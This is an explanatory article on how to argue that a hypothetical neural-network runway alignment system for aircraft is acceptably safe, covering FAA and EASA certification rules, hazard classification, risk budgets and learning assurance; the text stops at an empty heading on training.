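# Making the safety case for a neural network inside an aircraft system

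## What a safety case for a neural network in an aircraft has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Some writers call it an assurance case, a wider term that also covers properties such as security. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from example data. In an aircraft system, a network can estimate the aircraft's position from a camera image of a runway, but some of its estimates will be wrong. The safety case has to show that the aircraft stays acceptably safe despite these errors.

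Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) work through one such system in *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a study for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The system is meant to keep the aircraft's nose on the runway centreline after touchdown, while the aircraft slows to a stop. Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, photograph the runway, and each feeds its own neural network. From each image, the network computes the aircraft's sideways distance from the centreline and the angle between the aircraft's long axis and the centreline. A flight management system uses the three pairs of numbers to determine a correction, then commands the autopilot to make it. A pilot can override the autopilot in one version of the system, but nobody can in the other. The system is hypothetical and its images come from a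 flight simulator, so the study tests a way of arguing that such a system is safe and provides little evidence of how a real product would perform.

Other software crops and shrinks the image before the network receives it, and may convert the network's raw output into metres and degrees. The network and this surrounding software make up the perception component.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

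A safety case starts from a claim, for instance that the alignment system is acceptably safe on paved runways of a given width, in daylight. The evidence includes test results and hazard analyses. The argument breaks the claim into smaller claims and explains why the evidence is enough for each. The context specifies which aircraft and runways the claim covers and whose definition of "acceptably" applies. Most cases also rest on assumptions that they do not argue for. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) gives a typical example. A team may conclude that it has eliminated all the hazards it identified, but this supports the safety claim only if it identified all the credible hazards.

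Engineers in other fields will recognise most of this, except the argument. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, says that standards essentially specify only the evidence a developer must produce. In a safety case, the developer chooses the evidence and must give a rationale for it. That suits new technology, but a one-off argument may have no readers beyond its developers and the regulator, whereas many people have scrutinised a published standard and years of service have tested it. Rushby could also point to the older method's excellent record. As of 2015, nobody had traced a serious aeroplane incident to faulty software, though investigators had traced some to faulty requirements that the software then carried out.

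### Certification and the standards behind it

Certification is a legal finding by an authority, after examining a design, that it complies with the rules. For large aeroplanes in the United States, the central rule on systems is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations, one of several rules that the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) made consistent with each other. The section is short, and Rushby notes that the regulations do not mention software. Advisory circulars provide the detail. The circular for this rule, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), has no legal force. It describes one acceptable way to show compliance, and an applicant may propose another.

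So a good safety case does not by itself bring a certificate, because the authority must also accept that this kind of argument and evidence shows compliance with its rules. In ordinary projects the question hardly comes up. The applicant follows recognised industry standards and the reasoning stays inside them. Three of these standards matter here:

- **ARP4754B** covers the development of the aircraft and its systems. In SAE International's *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), the standards body includes both validation (are these the right requirements?) and verification (does the design meet them?).
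- **ARP4761A** covers safety assessment, the work of finding out what could go wrong and how bad it would be. SAE International's *ARP4761A Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023) applies mainly to new or changed designs and leaves aircraft already in service to other documents.
- **DO-178C** covers software. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one means of compliance among possible others, on condition that an applicant who chooses it follows it in all applicable respects.

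A team first lists what the aircraft must do, such as steer along the runway after touchdown. For each function, the team asks what would happen if it stopped or went wrong, and sets safety requirements based on the answer. It divides those requirements among systems, then among pieces of equipment and software. After building the parts, the team verifies them level by level, up to the whole aircraft.

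Holloway and Graydon made explicit the safety case that DO-178C leaves unstated. For the less critical software at level D, the top claim is that the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety. This claim rests on two others, that the software's high-level requirements faithfully refine the system's requirements for it and that the finished code satisfies those high-level requirements. The argument does not show that the system's requirements are right, because DO-178C relies on a separate safety process for that. The standard also often gives no reason why meeting a group of its objectives is enough. Its users have been able to accept this gap because the method works for conventional code. A developer who wants to use a neural network cannot rely on that record and has to write down the missing reasons.

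### Severity, probability and rigour

In safety assessment, a failure condition is a state of the aircraft or system caused by one or more failures or errors. Analysts classify each condition by its worst effect on the aircraft and people. The class determines how often the condition may occur and sets the development assurance level (DAL), a grade from A to E that determines how strictly engineers must develop the function or item concerned.

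The effects and probabilities in the table come from the FAA's circular. The letters follow the ARP4754 scheme, which Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) reproduce in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*. DO-178C uses the same scale, from A for catastrophic to E for no effect, according to *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* in the trade publication Mobility Engineering.

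| Severity | Typical worst effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No requirement | E |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 10⁻³ (no calculation required) | D |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ | B |
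| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | A |

These figures apply to large aeroplanes. "Average probability per flight hour" normally means the chance that the condition arises on a typical flight, divided by the length of that flight in hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains the smallest figure as follows. If all systems together may cause at most one accident in ten million hours, and a large aircraft has about a hundred failure conditions that could kill, each condition can be allowed only one in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than three centuries to log a billion hours, so nobody can confirm such a figure by counting failures in flight. Analysts have to calculate it from figures for the individual parts and an argument about how those parts combine.

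The last two columns of the table apply to different kinds of failure. Probabilities suit things that break at a measurable rate, like a power supply. A mistake in a requirement or a line of code has no such rate, and engineers cannot test a complex system in every possible state. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance for these mistakes, which means planned, systematic work to find and correct errors, with more rigour where the consequences are worse. Level A refers to the rigour of that work and does not mean that anyone has measured the software failing less than once in a billion hours.

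The FAA also treats probability figures as only part of the evidence, so a design that meets them may still fall short of the rule. No single failure may lead to a catastrophe, and any set of failures that the applicant cannot show to be independent counts as a single failure. If low sun can dazzle three cameras at once, for example, their three wrong outputs may count as one failure.

### How a perception network comes to work

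A network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. Paul and colleagues borrowed a tiny one for their study. Its makers cropped the sky and the aircraft's nose out of each picture, turned it grey, and reduced it to a grid of 8 by 16 brightness values. The network converts those 128 values into the two numbers, distance and angle, through a few layers of multiplication and addition. If the 128 values count as the first of the four layers in the published description, the network has about 2,300 weights. Networks for serious image work have millions or billions of weights.

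The makers trained the network on 179,327 simulated images, each labeled with the true distance and angle. A training program ran the images through the network, measured how far the two outputs were from the true values, and adjusted the weights to reduce the error. It went through the whole collection 200 times. The makers then froze the weights and tested the network on 26,396 images they had set aside.

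Freezing a network matters for safety because the network that flies is then the same one that engineers tested. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2023) lists what determines a frozen network's output when both training and use are free of randomness: the training code, the starting weights, the training data, the code that runs the network in flight, and the current image. Only the image changes in the air. A network that kept learning in service would no longer match the tested one, and the framework excludes such networks.

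They compare the network with radar to show what is new about the problem. A radar sends out energy whose behaviour physicists understand, so an engineer can model each step from pulse to detection and work out from the parts how the whole system behaves. A camera image depends on light, weather, background and other factors that nobody can model completely, so the engineer trains a network on the whole task and measures its performance statistically.

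### Why tracing requirements to code fails

Under DO-178C, developers link every requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of those lines and the test results. They also trace each line back to a requirement, so that the program contains no code without a reason. For a requirement such as "announce a failure when the three inputs disagree for ten consecutive cycles", an engineer can point to the code that compares the inputs and the code that counts the cycles.

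The network is required to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline. The code that runs it only multiplies and adds, and the same code could run a network trained for a different task. A reviewer could trace every line of the code to a requirement and still not know whether the angle is right, because the network's behaviour is determined by its weights. Durand and colleagues explain why the weights are hard to trace to requirements. There are often millions of them, and different subsets matter for different images. None comes from physics or from a requirement, and the intermediate quantities they produce usually have no meaning a reader could check.

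A neural network's training data determines part of the behavior that written requirements used to specify. If the training images contain no wet runways, inspecting the code will not reveal the gap. Paul and colleagues therefore wrote a detailed requirement that the training set include every known natural variation that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions. This is the idea behind learning assurance, which is planned work to show that a trained model and its data meet their requirements. Five years earlier, SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) had examined how well the existing standards fit machine learning and outlined what a new one would need.

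Some error also remains even when everyone has done the work properly. A runway network trained only on morning images scored an error of 2.3 on new morning images and 103 on night ones (the score is the sum of the squared errors of both outputs). Training on all four conditions in the set (morning, afternoon, overcast and night) helped a great deal. That network scored between 2.7 and 3.7 by day but still 15.7 at night, although a quarter of its training images were night images. In conventional software, a wrong answer under normal conditions is a bug to be fixed, whereas these errors are part of the known performance of a successfully trained network. More data can make them rarer, but there are too many possible images to test them all.

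One response, from Durand and colleagues, is to treat the network much as engineers treat hardware, without requiring it to be as transparent as code. They would measure how often it fails across its operational design domain (ODD), the stated range of conditions, such as light, weather and runway type, in which it is meant to work. This is practical and spares the regulator from judging each new network design, but it depends heavily on the test data, which must match the conditions the aircraft will meet. Paul and colleagues still list as open problems how to test that match in complex conditions and how to assign failure probabilities to networks as engineers do to sensors.

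### When a wrong output becomes an aircraft failure

The established vocabulary has no good word for a wrong estimate from a network that is working as intended. In the FAA's terms, an error is a mistake by a person, such as a crew member, mechanic or developer, and a failure is an event after which a part no longer works as intended. A network's estimate can be ten metres off on one unusual image without either having occurred. Paul and colleagues call such an output acceptable behaviour for the model, but still classify it as a failure condition of the component if it can contribute to something worse at a higher level of the system. That seems right, because whether a wrong estimate is dangerous depends on how the rest of the aircraft uses it.

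Suppose an aircraft is rolling along the runway centreline and one of its three networks estimates that it is ten metres to the right. If the error lasts for a single image, the autopilot barely begins to turn left before the next image cancels the command. If the flight management system compares the three networks and discards the one that disagrees, the autopilot never receives the error. But if all three networks make the same mistake for several seconds, the autopilot completes its correction and the aircraft ends up ten metres left of the centreline, at the edge of a runway twenty metres wide, while every network still places it on the centreline. This is a misleading output, meaning a wrong output that the system presents as valid and nobody detects. The error was the same size in all three cases, but it became an aircraft failure only when it lasted, went undetected and the autopilot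 acted on it.

Engineers can design against each of those conditions outside the network, often with ordinary software that they can trace in the usual way. For example, Paul and colleagues place the ten-cycle rule in the flight management system because the network has no information that would reveal its own mistake. The protection the rule gives depends partly on the cycle rate. An aircraft rolling at 30 metres per second covers 30 metres before the warning at ten cycles a second, but 300 metres at one cycle a second. The rule also reacts only to disagreement, so three networks that are wrong in the same way will never set it off.

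The safety case therefore has to show that wrong outputs will persist, escape detection and steer the aircraft no more often than the severity of the result allows. It does not have to claim that the network is always right, which would be false. A designer cannot meet this requirement simply by discarding every doubtful image, because the aircraft still needs a source of steering, and Paul and colleagues rate the loss of steering during landing as catastrophic too.

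## Assessing the hazards and setting targets

The acceptable rate of wrong outputs from the network depends on what a wrong output can do to the aircraft. Engineers therefore start with the aircraft's functions and consider the network last. They carry out a functional hazard assessment to work out what happens when a function stops or goes wrong.

The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the circular behind the severity table, advises applicants to assess the hazards before any detailed safety analysis and to update the assessment as the design develops. At the level of the whole aircraft, the severity of a failure does not depend on how the function is built. Losing steering just after touchdown is equally dangerous whether the steering relies on a neural network or a radio beam, so a team can set its safety target before training a network.

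### The parts of the system

The runway alignment system of Paul and colleagues has three cameras, three perception units, a flight management system and an autopilot. Each perception unit contains a trained network and an input filter, which rejects any image too unlike the training data. The flight management system can combine the units' outputs with data from other sensors before it decides on a correction.

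Some of these parts are hypothetical. Flight management systems do not currently land aircraft, and Paul and colleagues do not specify how the filter would recognise an unsuitable image. They also assumed level A from the start because they wanted a demanding test for their method. Their hazard assessment is therefore a good guide to the procedure, but weaker evidence that a real system of this kind would receive the same classification.

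The safety targets also depend on the type of aircraft. The training images simulate a Cessna Caravan, a small aeroplane, and small aircraft have their own standard, the *Standard Practice for Safety Assessment of Systems and Equipment in Small Aircraft*. Paul and colleagues cite the FAA circular for large aeroplanes in their text and the one for smaller aeroplanes in their machine-readable version. A real project would have to decide which guidance applies before setting targets. The figures below are for large aeroplanes.

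### Working down from steering to the network

The team records the assessment in a worksheet with a row for each failure condition. Each row gives the function, what goes wrong with it, the phase of flight, the effects, the severity and the reason for it, the minimum DAL, and how the team will verify that the design meets the target. Analysts consider each condition in every phase, from standing at the gate to landing, and add a row wherever the severity changes. For example, losing runway steering harms nobody at cruising altitude. The rows that matter here are for landing, which begins when the pilot or autopilot raises the nose just before touchdown and normally ends when the aircraft stops or leaves the runway.

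For each function, the analysts consider loss and malfunction separately. Paul and colleagues found one of each at all three levels of their system:

| Level | Function lost | Function wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment system | Loss of steering | Incorrect steering |
| The three perception units together | No correction data from any unit | Misleading correction data |
| One network | Out-of-distribution input: the filter rejects the image, so the network produces no output | Robustness failure: the network computes wrong numbers from a slightly distorted image |

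The top row describes what happens to the aircraft, and each lower row gives a possible cause of the event in the row above. If all three units stop supplying data, the flight management system cannot locate the centreline and steering is lost. If the units together supply misleading data, the system commands a turn in the wrong direction.

At the network level, a robustness failure comes from ordinary disturbances that the training images did not include, such as noise, tilt or stretching. Input can move out of distribution slowly. Paul and colleagues give the example of images that no longer resemble those used in training after sensor updates or a change of processor.

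The bottom row simplifies how a real system would behave. An out-of-distribution image leads to loss of data only if the filter rejects it. If the filter lets it through, the network will probably still produce two numbers, which may be badly wrong. Out-of-distribution images therefore belong in the other column as well.

The table also has no row for the most common kind of network error, a wrong output for a clear, ordinary image like those the network was trained on. Paul and colleagues say that their list is incomplete, and a real worksheet needs a row for this error. It is easy to forget because analysts are used to looking for failures, and here every component appears to be working normally. The camera works, the filter correctly accepts the image, and the output is plausible. An output of "four metres left, one degree right" will pass any test for impossible values, even if the aircraft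 is on the centreline.

The FAA also expects applicants to examine functions in combination, because two failures together can be worse than either alone. Suppose the same cameras fed a separate system that warned the crew when the aircraft drifted off the centreline. A single problem with the images could then remove both the guidance and the warning.

### Why loss and wrong output are both catastrophic

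Paul and colleagues justify the catastrophic rating only by saying that the aircraft loses its ability to land safely. A certification authority would also want to know how fast the aircraft is moving when it leaves the runway. The American, European, Brazilian and Canadian authorities agreed on speed criteria in *Runway Excursion Hazard Classification* (2024), a paper from CATA, their joint group on large aeroplanes. If an aircraft leaves the side of the runway at more than 60 knots, the failure is catastrophic. Between 30 and 60 knots it is at least hazardous, and at 30 knots or less at least major.

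An excursion begins when any part of the landing gear leaves the runway. An industry working group proposed a milder treatment for cases where some of the main gear stays on the runway. CATA rejected the proposal because nobody can be sure of steering or braking an aircraft that is partly off the runway.

An airliner typically touches down at well over 100 knots. If it loses steering, a crosswind can push it sideways. CATA wants every assessment to assume a crosswind of at least 10 knots. If the guidance is misleading, the autopilot steers the aircraft off the runway. In either case the aircraft can leave the runway at more than 60 knots, so both conditions belong in the same class.

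The danger falls as the aircraft slows, but the system has to work from the moment of touchdown, so its classification is based on the worst moment. At 30 metres per second (about 58 knots), speed alone would suggest a hazardous rating, but CATA warns against relying on a speed so close to a boundary.

A pilot's ability to override the autopilot does not necessarily lower the severity rating. The FAA allows crew action to lower it if the crew can notice the problem and respond in time, but the applicant must also consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. An aircraft moving at 60 metres per second and pointing three degrees off the centreline drifts sideways by about three metres a second. If it has eight metres to spare, the pilot has less than three seconds to respond. One use that Paul and colleagues have in mind is landing an aircraft whose pilots are incapacitated, as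 they were on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005.

Failure of the system is rated catastrophic with or without a pilot. That rating seems right for misleading guidance. It is more debatable for a loss of guidance that the system announces at once to an alert pilot with a clear view of the runway. A real worksheet might give that case a separate row.

A system that only advises the pilot can receive a much lower class. *Safety Process for AI-based Application* (Dalla Corte, 2026), a master's thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, assesses a helicopter system also called a runway alignment system. Its network uses the last twelve seconds of flight data to predict how the helicopter's position will change over the next ten. A cockpit display then shows the pilot a correction towards the centreline. The system works by day in good visibility, from 3,000 feet down to 50, and has no connection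 to the controls.

Dalla Corte classes misleading guidance from this system as major, which leads to level C, because a wrong correction on the display could draw the helicopter off its path. Loss of guidance is only minor, because the pilot can see the runway and land without help. It leads to level D, even if the system does not tell the crew. If the monitor lets unsuitable data through, the failure is treated as misleading guidance, and if it blocks good data, as a loss of guidance.

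An advisory display belongs in the lower class only if the pilot has another way to judge the aircraft's position. In fog, a pilot without one would have to follow the display, so its errors would matter almost as much as an autopilot's.

### Turning hazards into requirements

Some requirements follow directly from the function. Paul and colleagues require the perception unit to compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway centreline during approach and landing. The network must compute this angle whenever it receives a filtered image.

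These requirements would be hard to use. They omit the sideways distance, although the network produces it and the flight management system needs it. They also set no limit on error, so a network that was always twenty degrees wrong would arguably comply. A reviewer should ask for requirements that cover both outputs and state the largest acceptable error in each, how long a larger error may last, and the conditions in which these limits apply.

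The acceptable error has to come from the aircraft and the runway. Dalla Corte suggests looking first for a regulation that sets it, then for the tolerance of an equivalent conventional system. If there is neither, a team can take the largest deviation the whole system can stand and divide it by the amount by which the system amplifies the network's error:

**acceptable network error = largest acceptable deviation ÷ amplification**

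As an invented example, suppose a runway is 20 metres wide and the aircraft's main wheels are 4 metres apart. An aircraft on the centreline can move 8 metres sideways before a wheel reaches the edge. If the team reserves 3 metres for wind and autopilot delays, 5 metres remain. If the autopilot tends to overshoot, so that each metre of network error moves the aircraft 1.25 metres, the network may be wrong by at most 4 metres. Dalla Corte's helicopter system has a tolerance of 0.2 nautical miles (about 370 metres), taken from a navigation standard for the approach. That tolerance would be too large for steering on a runway.

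The tolerance holds only for the assumed runway width. CATA wants the flight manual to state that width, and it wants a new assessment before the aircraft is used on narrower runways. The authorities have found that applicants sometimes leave such assumptions out of the aircraft's requirements, so nobody rechecks them when the design changes.

Other requirements come from the hazards. In DO-178C, a derived requirement is one that engineers cannot trace directly to a higher-level requirement. For example, the requirement to "compute the angle" does not imply training on noisy or tilted images. Paul and colleagues asked how the network could produce misleading output, and as a result required the training data to include all known natural variations. To be testable, this requirement needs an agreed list of variations, such as glare, rain, worn paint and tyre marks, and the list will omit any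 that nobody has thought of.

Better training data will not remove every error, so some derived requirements have to fall on neighbouring components. The most important one here is the ten-cycle rule, under which the flight management system announces a failure if all three inputs keep disagreeing. Its wording leaves several matters open:

- "Disagree" needs a number. If each network may be wrong by 4 metres, two acceptable outputs can differ by 8 metres, and a limit of 5 metres would raise alarms about networks that meet their requirements.
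- If two networks agree and the third does not, the rule does not apply. Another requirement has to specify which value the system uses, and it has to allow for the possibility that the two matching networks are wrong.
- If the inputs disagree for nine cycles and agree for one, the count starts again. A fault that comes and goes could avoid the alarm indefinitely.
- An announcement does not steer the aircraft. In the version without a pilot, some other component has to respond to it.

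Whether ten cycles is quick enough depends on how long the handover to a fallback takes.

The cameras need requirements too. Their software has to crop and shrink images in flight exactly as it did for training and testing, or the test results may no longer apply. Paul and colleagues assume that it does and leave the team responsible for the camera units to verify this. In a real project, it should be a written requirement on that team, because a camera supplier who improves the resizing software may not know that a network depends on the old version.

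### A risk budget for one landing

A budget shows whether these requirements are strict enough when taken together. The FAA supplies the principle. If a failure is catastrophic when nobody is told about it, then the combination of the failure and the missing warning must be extremely improbable. For the runway system, the simplest form is:

**chance of undetected misleading guidance = chance of a sustained network error × chance that the check misses it**

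A sustained error is one that stays outside the tolerance long enough for an autopilot following it to take a wheel off the runway. The check compares the three networks, and it misses the error if it passes the wrong value as valid.

If a sustained error occurred in one landing in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) and the check missed one in 100 of those errors (10⁻²), one landing in a million would have undetected misleading guidance (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶). Both input figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured either for this system.

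The target for a catastrophic condition is 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, so a probability per landing has to be converted. For a condition that arises only in certain phases of flight, the FAA has the applicant calculate the probability per flight and divide it by one hour, however long the flight lasts. With one landing per flight, 10⁻⁶ per landing therefore counts as 10⁻⁶ per flight hour. That is a thousand times the target, and the FAA normally allows the target to be exceeded by a factor of only about three. Dividing by the length of a ten-hour flight would lower the figure to 10⁻⁷ without making the landing any safer.

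Equipment failure rates are usually given per operating hour and also need converting. A camera that fails once in 100,000 hours and is working at touchdown has about a 10⁻⁷ chance of failing during a 36-second landing roll.

#### What each factor has to include

The error rate has to hold in the worst conditions for which the system is designed. The FAA usually expects applicants to assume a probability of one that the aircraft will meet such conditions. If a tenth of all landings take place at night and nearly all the sustained errors occur then, an average rate of 10⁻⁴ per landing means a rate of about 10⁻³ per night landing, and the budget should use the night rate.

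The miss rate is the chance that the check fails when a network is wrong. It is high if the networks tend to make the same mistakes, so it depends on how independent the networks and the check are.

The check can also be broken without anyone knowing. One method the FAA accepts for limiting such hidden faults is to inspect often enough that the chance of one being present stays below 1 in 1,000. If the comparison software were perfect but its hardware only just met that limit, the check would still miss one error in 1,000. The probability of an undetected error would then be 10⁻⁷ per landing, a hundred times too high.

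The team could instead try to improve the network, but with the miss rate still at 10⁻², sustained errors would have to fall to 10⁻⁷ per landing. To show that by testing alone, with 95 per cent confidence, the team would need about 30 million representative landings with no sustained errors. Showing even the original rate of 10⁻⁴ would take about 30,000 such landings. The amount of testing required is a strong reason to look for improvements in the rest of the system.

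#### Accuracy is not the safety target

The network's accuracy cannot go straight into the budget, because the same accuracy can produce different rates of sustained errors. Suppose that a network is within tolerance on 99.9 per cent of images and processes 300 images in each landing. In 1,000 landings it will get 300 images wrong. If these errors are scattered across the landings, the aircraft barely moves off course. If they all fall in one landing, the network is wrong from touchdown to stop, and the rate of sustained errors is 10⁻³ per landing.

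Dalla Corte sets an accuracy limit for the helicopter system's network and a failure rate for its hardware. Because the system's worst failure is major, no more than 5 per cent of the network's outputs may exceed the tolerance, with an additional margin for performance on new data. At five outputs a second, 5 per cent would be 900 outputs an hour, whereas the hardware may cause a major failure no more than once in 100,000 hours. The 5 per cent limit tests whether training has succeeded, but meeting it does not show that misleading guidance is rare enough. Dalla Corte proposes no accuracy limits for hazardous or catastrophic functions, because guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does not yet cover machine learning in those roles.

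#### Loss of guidance needs its own budget

Making the check stricter, for example by lowering the difference at which two outputs count as disagreeing, reduces the miss rate but also rejects more good outputs. The FAA expects applicants to assess these false alarms. They matter a great deal here because every rejection removes guidance that the aircraft needs.

The next table compares two invented settings for the check. In both, a sustained error occurs in one landing in 10,000. The system withdraws guidance whenever the check raises an alarm, and a fallback then fails once in 1,000 attempts. The loose check misses one error in 100 and raises a false alarm in one landing in 100,000. The strict check misses one error in 1,000 but raises a false alarm in one landing in 1,000.

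| Chance per landing | Loose check | Strict check |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected misleading guidance | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Guidance withdrawn | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |
| Guidance withdrawn and fallback fails | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The strict check makes misleading guidance ten times rarer but loss of steering ten times more common. Loss of steering becomes the main hazard, and the combined risk rises slightly, from about 1.1 to 1.2 in a million landings. A team that tracked only misleading guidance would report a tenfold improvement and miss this increase.

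Neither setting is acceptable, because each of the two catastrophic conditions has its own limit of 10⁻⁹. Without a fallback, even the loose check would leave the aircraft without steering about once in 9,000 landings. A system that could identify the faulty network and continue with the other two would withdraw guidance less often, but only if those two were right.

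## Agreeing with the aviation authority what evidence will count

The error rates in a risk budget have to come from evidence about the network, and the certification authority decides whether that evidence is good enough. An applicant should agree with the authority on what evidence it will accept before training the network. If the authority objects to simulated images after the team has trained and tested the network on them, the team may have to film hundreds of real landings and start again.

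For a conventional system, the applicant would propose ARP4754B, ARP4761A and DO-178C, and the authority would normally agree. Those standards still suit most of the runway alignment system, including the flight management system and the code that does the network's arithmetic, but they include no method for showing that the network's weights are right. Europe's rules on this are still a proposal and the industry standard is a draft, so applicants have to agree a method with the authority for each project.

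### What to bring to the first meetings

The FAA expects its existing rules to be adequate for neural networks that do not change in service, according to its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024). Those rules require a system to perform its intended function and the designer to mitigate failures to an acceptable level, whatever the technology. There is no agreed way yet to show that a network complies, so the applicant and the FAA work one out in an issue paper, which records an open question and how they settle it. The result can become a special condition, an extra requirement that an authority writes for a novel feature.

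EASA's 2023 AI Roadmap 2.0 reports that the agency already applies its machine learning guidance to certification projects through special conditions.

In *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation*, EASA (2026) recommends that authorities ask for six things before discussing a detailed approval route: the intended function, the operational limits, the human role, the sources of data, the validation evidence and the plan for monitoring after deployment. The runway alignment system of Paul and colleagues would be weakest on the sources of data, since all their images come from a flight simulator. The applicant should also bring the hazard assessment, because the authority may refuse to consider the network at all if a failure would be too severe.

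### EASA's AI levels and its limit on criticality

EASA classifies a system by how much authority people keep over it. The levels in the table come from Issue 2 of its Concept Paper (2024), which gives guidance on machine learning. The examples apply the levels to landing.

| Level | Division of authority | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The system supplies information | A display shows the distance from the centreline |
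| 1B | The system helps a person choose | A display suggests going around |
| 2A | The system acts, and a person can check every decision and intervene in every action | The autopilot steers while a pilot watches |
| 2B | The system takes some decisions itself and shares tasks with a person, who can still intervene | A virtual co-pilot divides the work of landing with the pilot |
| 3A | The system decides and acts, and a person can override it for safety after an alert | One remote operator supervises several aircraft |
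| 3B | The system decides and acts with nobody involved | The aircraft lands itself and nobody can override it |

A system's highest capability determines its level, so a system designed to land an aircraft whose pilots are incapacitated is at Level 3 on every flight, even with two healthy pilots on board. Issue 2 covers only Levels 1 and 2.

The version with a pilot looks like Level 2A, but only if the pilot can really intervene. Just after touchdown, the pilot may have less than three seconds to do so. EASA warned in its 2026 paper that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and Issue 2 tells applicants to assume the higher level when in doubt.

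EASA sets a firm limit on criticality. For networks trained on labelled examples, it will at first accept only parts developed to level C or below, because experience with the guidance is limited and nobody yet has an accepted way to meet some of the harder objectives at levels A and B. EASA also rules out lowering the assurance level of items inside what it calls the AI/ML constituent, which is close to what this text calls the perception component. The applicant cannot put three networks in one constituent and claim that each needs less rigour because the others back it up.

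The runway alignment system fails this test as it stands, because loss of steering and incorrect steering are both catastrophic. Dalla Corte's advisory display for helicopters, at level C, would pass. An applicant with a catastrophic function has to wait, offer a less critical use first, or find an architecture in which the network itself does not have to meet level A.

### Learning assurance and the W-shaped process

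EASA defines learning assurance as the planned, systematic work that shows, with adequate confidence, that the team has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements at a specified level of performance, generalise (perform well on images it has never processed), and be robust to small disturbances.

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. The left arm goes down from requirements to code, and the right arm comes back up through tests to the requirements. EASA's learning process is a W because the team goes down and up twice. The first V leads from requirements through data and training to a verified model on the development computers. In the second, the team implements that model on the aircraft's computer and verifies it again. The FAA divides the work at the same point, treating the trained model as a mathematical function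 and its implementation as traditional engineering.

#### Requirements and the operational design domain

The team starts with the system-level requirements that apply to the perception component, such as a maximum acceptable error of 4 metres, and adds requirements on the data. Both sets of requirements depend on the operational design domain (ODD).

EASA distinguishes the ODD from the operational domain of the whole system. The operational domain might be "daylight landings on paved runways in good visibility", which is enough detail for a pilot, but the people who collect images need more. The invented ranges below show how specific an ODD for the runway network would have to be.

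| Parameter | Sample range |
|---|---|
| Runway width | 20 to 45 metres |
| Centreline paint | At least 70 per cent intact, free of snow and standing water |
| Height of the sun | At least 5 degrees above the horizon |
| Visibility | At least 1,500 metres |
| Rain | Up to 2.5 millimetres an hour |
| Sideways distance from the centreline | Up to 8 metres either side |
| Angle to the centreline | Up to 10 degrees either side |
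| Speed | 0 to 70 metres per second |

Some ranges depend on each other, and EASA expects the applicant to state these dependencies. A low sun on a wet runway produces strong glare, so the team might allow operation in rain only when the sun is at least 20 degrees above the horizon.

Someone must also be able to tell whether each condition holds. A pilot can get the visibility from a weather report, but nobody measures the state of the paint during a landing. The team would have to survey the runways in advance and approve the system only for those that pass, or show that a monitor can recognise worn paint.

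The team can also use the ODD to work out how much testing full coverage would take. If they divide each of the eight parameters into four bands, there are 4⁸ = 65,536 combinations, and a single image of each would prove little. A common compromise is to test every pair of bands from different parameters, which requires covering only 448 combinations (28 pairs of parameters, with 16 combinations each). This can miss a problem that occurs only when three conditions are present at once, such as low sun, a wet surface and worn paint. The safety assessment should help the team choose which of these larger combinations to add.

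If the ODD is narrower than the operational domain, the system has to handle the conditions that only the operational domain covers. For example, if the aircraft may use runways whose paint is only half intact, but the network was not designed for such paint, EASA expects the component to keep performing its function there by some means. Outside the operational domain, the function cannot continue, so the system has to alert someone and have a safe procedure ready.

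#### Collecting and dividing the data

The team then collects images, labels them with the true distance and angle, and checks that the labels are correct and the images represent the whole operational design domain. Labels need their own accuracy requirement. If the satellite receiver that supplies the true position can be half a metre wrong, an output that appears to be 3.8 metres off may actually be 4.3 metres off and exceed the 4-metre limit. Simulated images have perfect labels, but the team must show that a network performs the same on them as on real ones.

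The team divides the images into three sets. It trains the network on the first and uses the second to compare versions and choose settings. Machine learning engineers call the second set validation data, which is confusing in aviation, where validation means checking that the requirements are right. The team keeps the third set for qualification, the test whose results go to the authority.

Reusing training images for qualification would show only that the network fits the data it was trained on. Using the qualification images to choose between versions of the network is a subtler mistake, because it tends to make the chosen version look more accurate than it is. Suppose a team trains twenty versions, each with a true error rate of 1 per cent, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. Each should make about ten errors, but some will make fewer by chance. If the versions' errors are unrelated,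 the best version will typically make about five. The team would pick that one and report an error rate of 0.5 per cent, half the true rate.

The team should set aside whole landings for qualification, and preferably whole runways and days, rather than a random selection of images. At 30 metres per second and ten images a second, the aircraft moves only 3 metres between images, so a random split would give nearly every qualification image a near-duplicate in the training set. An authority would want to know how the makers of the runway network chose their test images.

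A separate group should hold the qualification set, and the developers should not see the images or the detailed results. If the network fails and the developers use those results to improve it, they need new images for the next attempt.

#### Training and verifying the model

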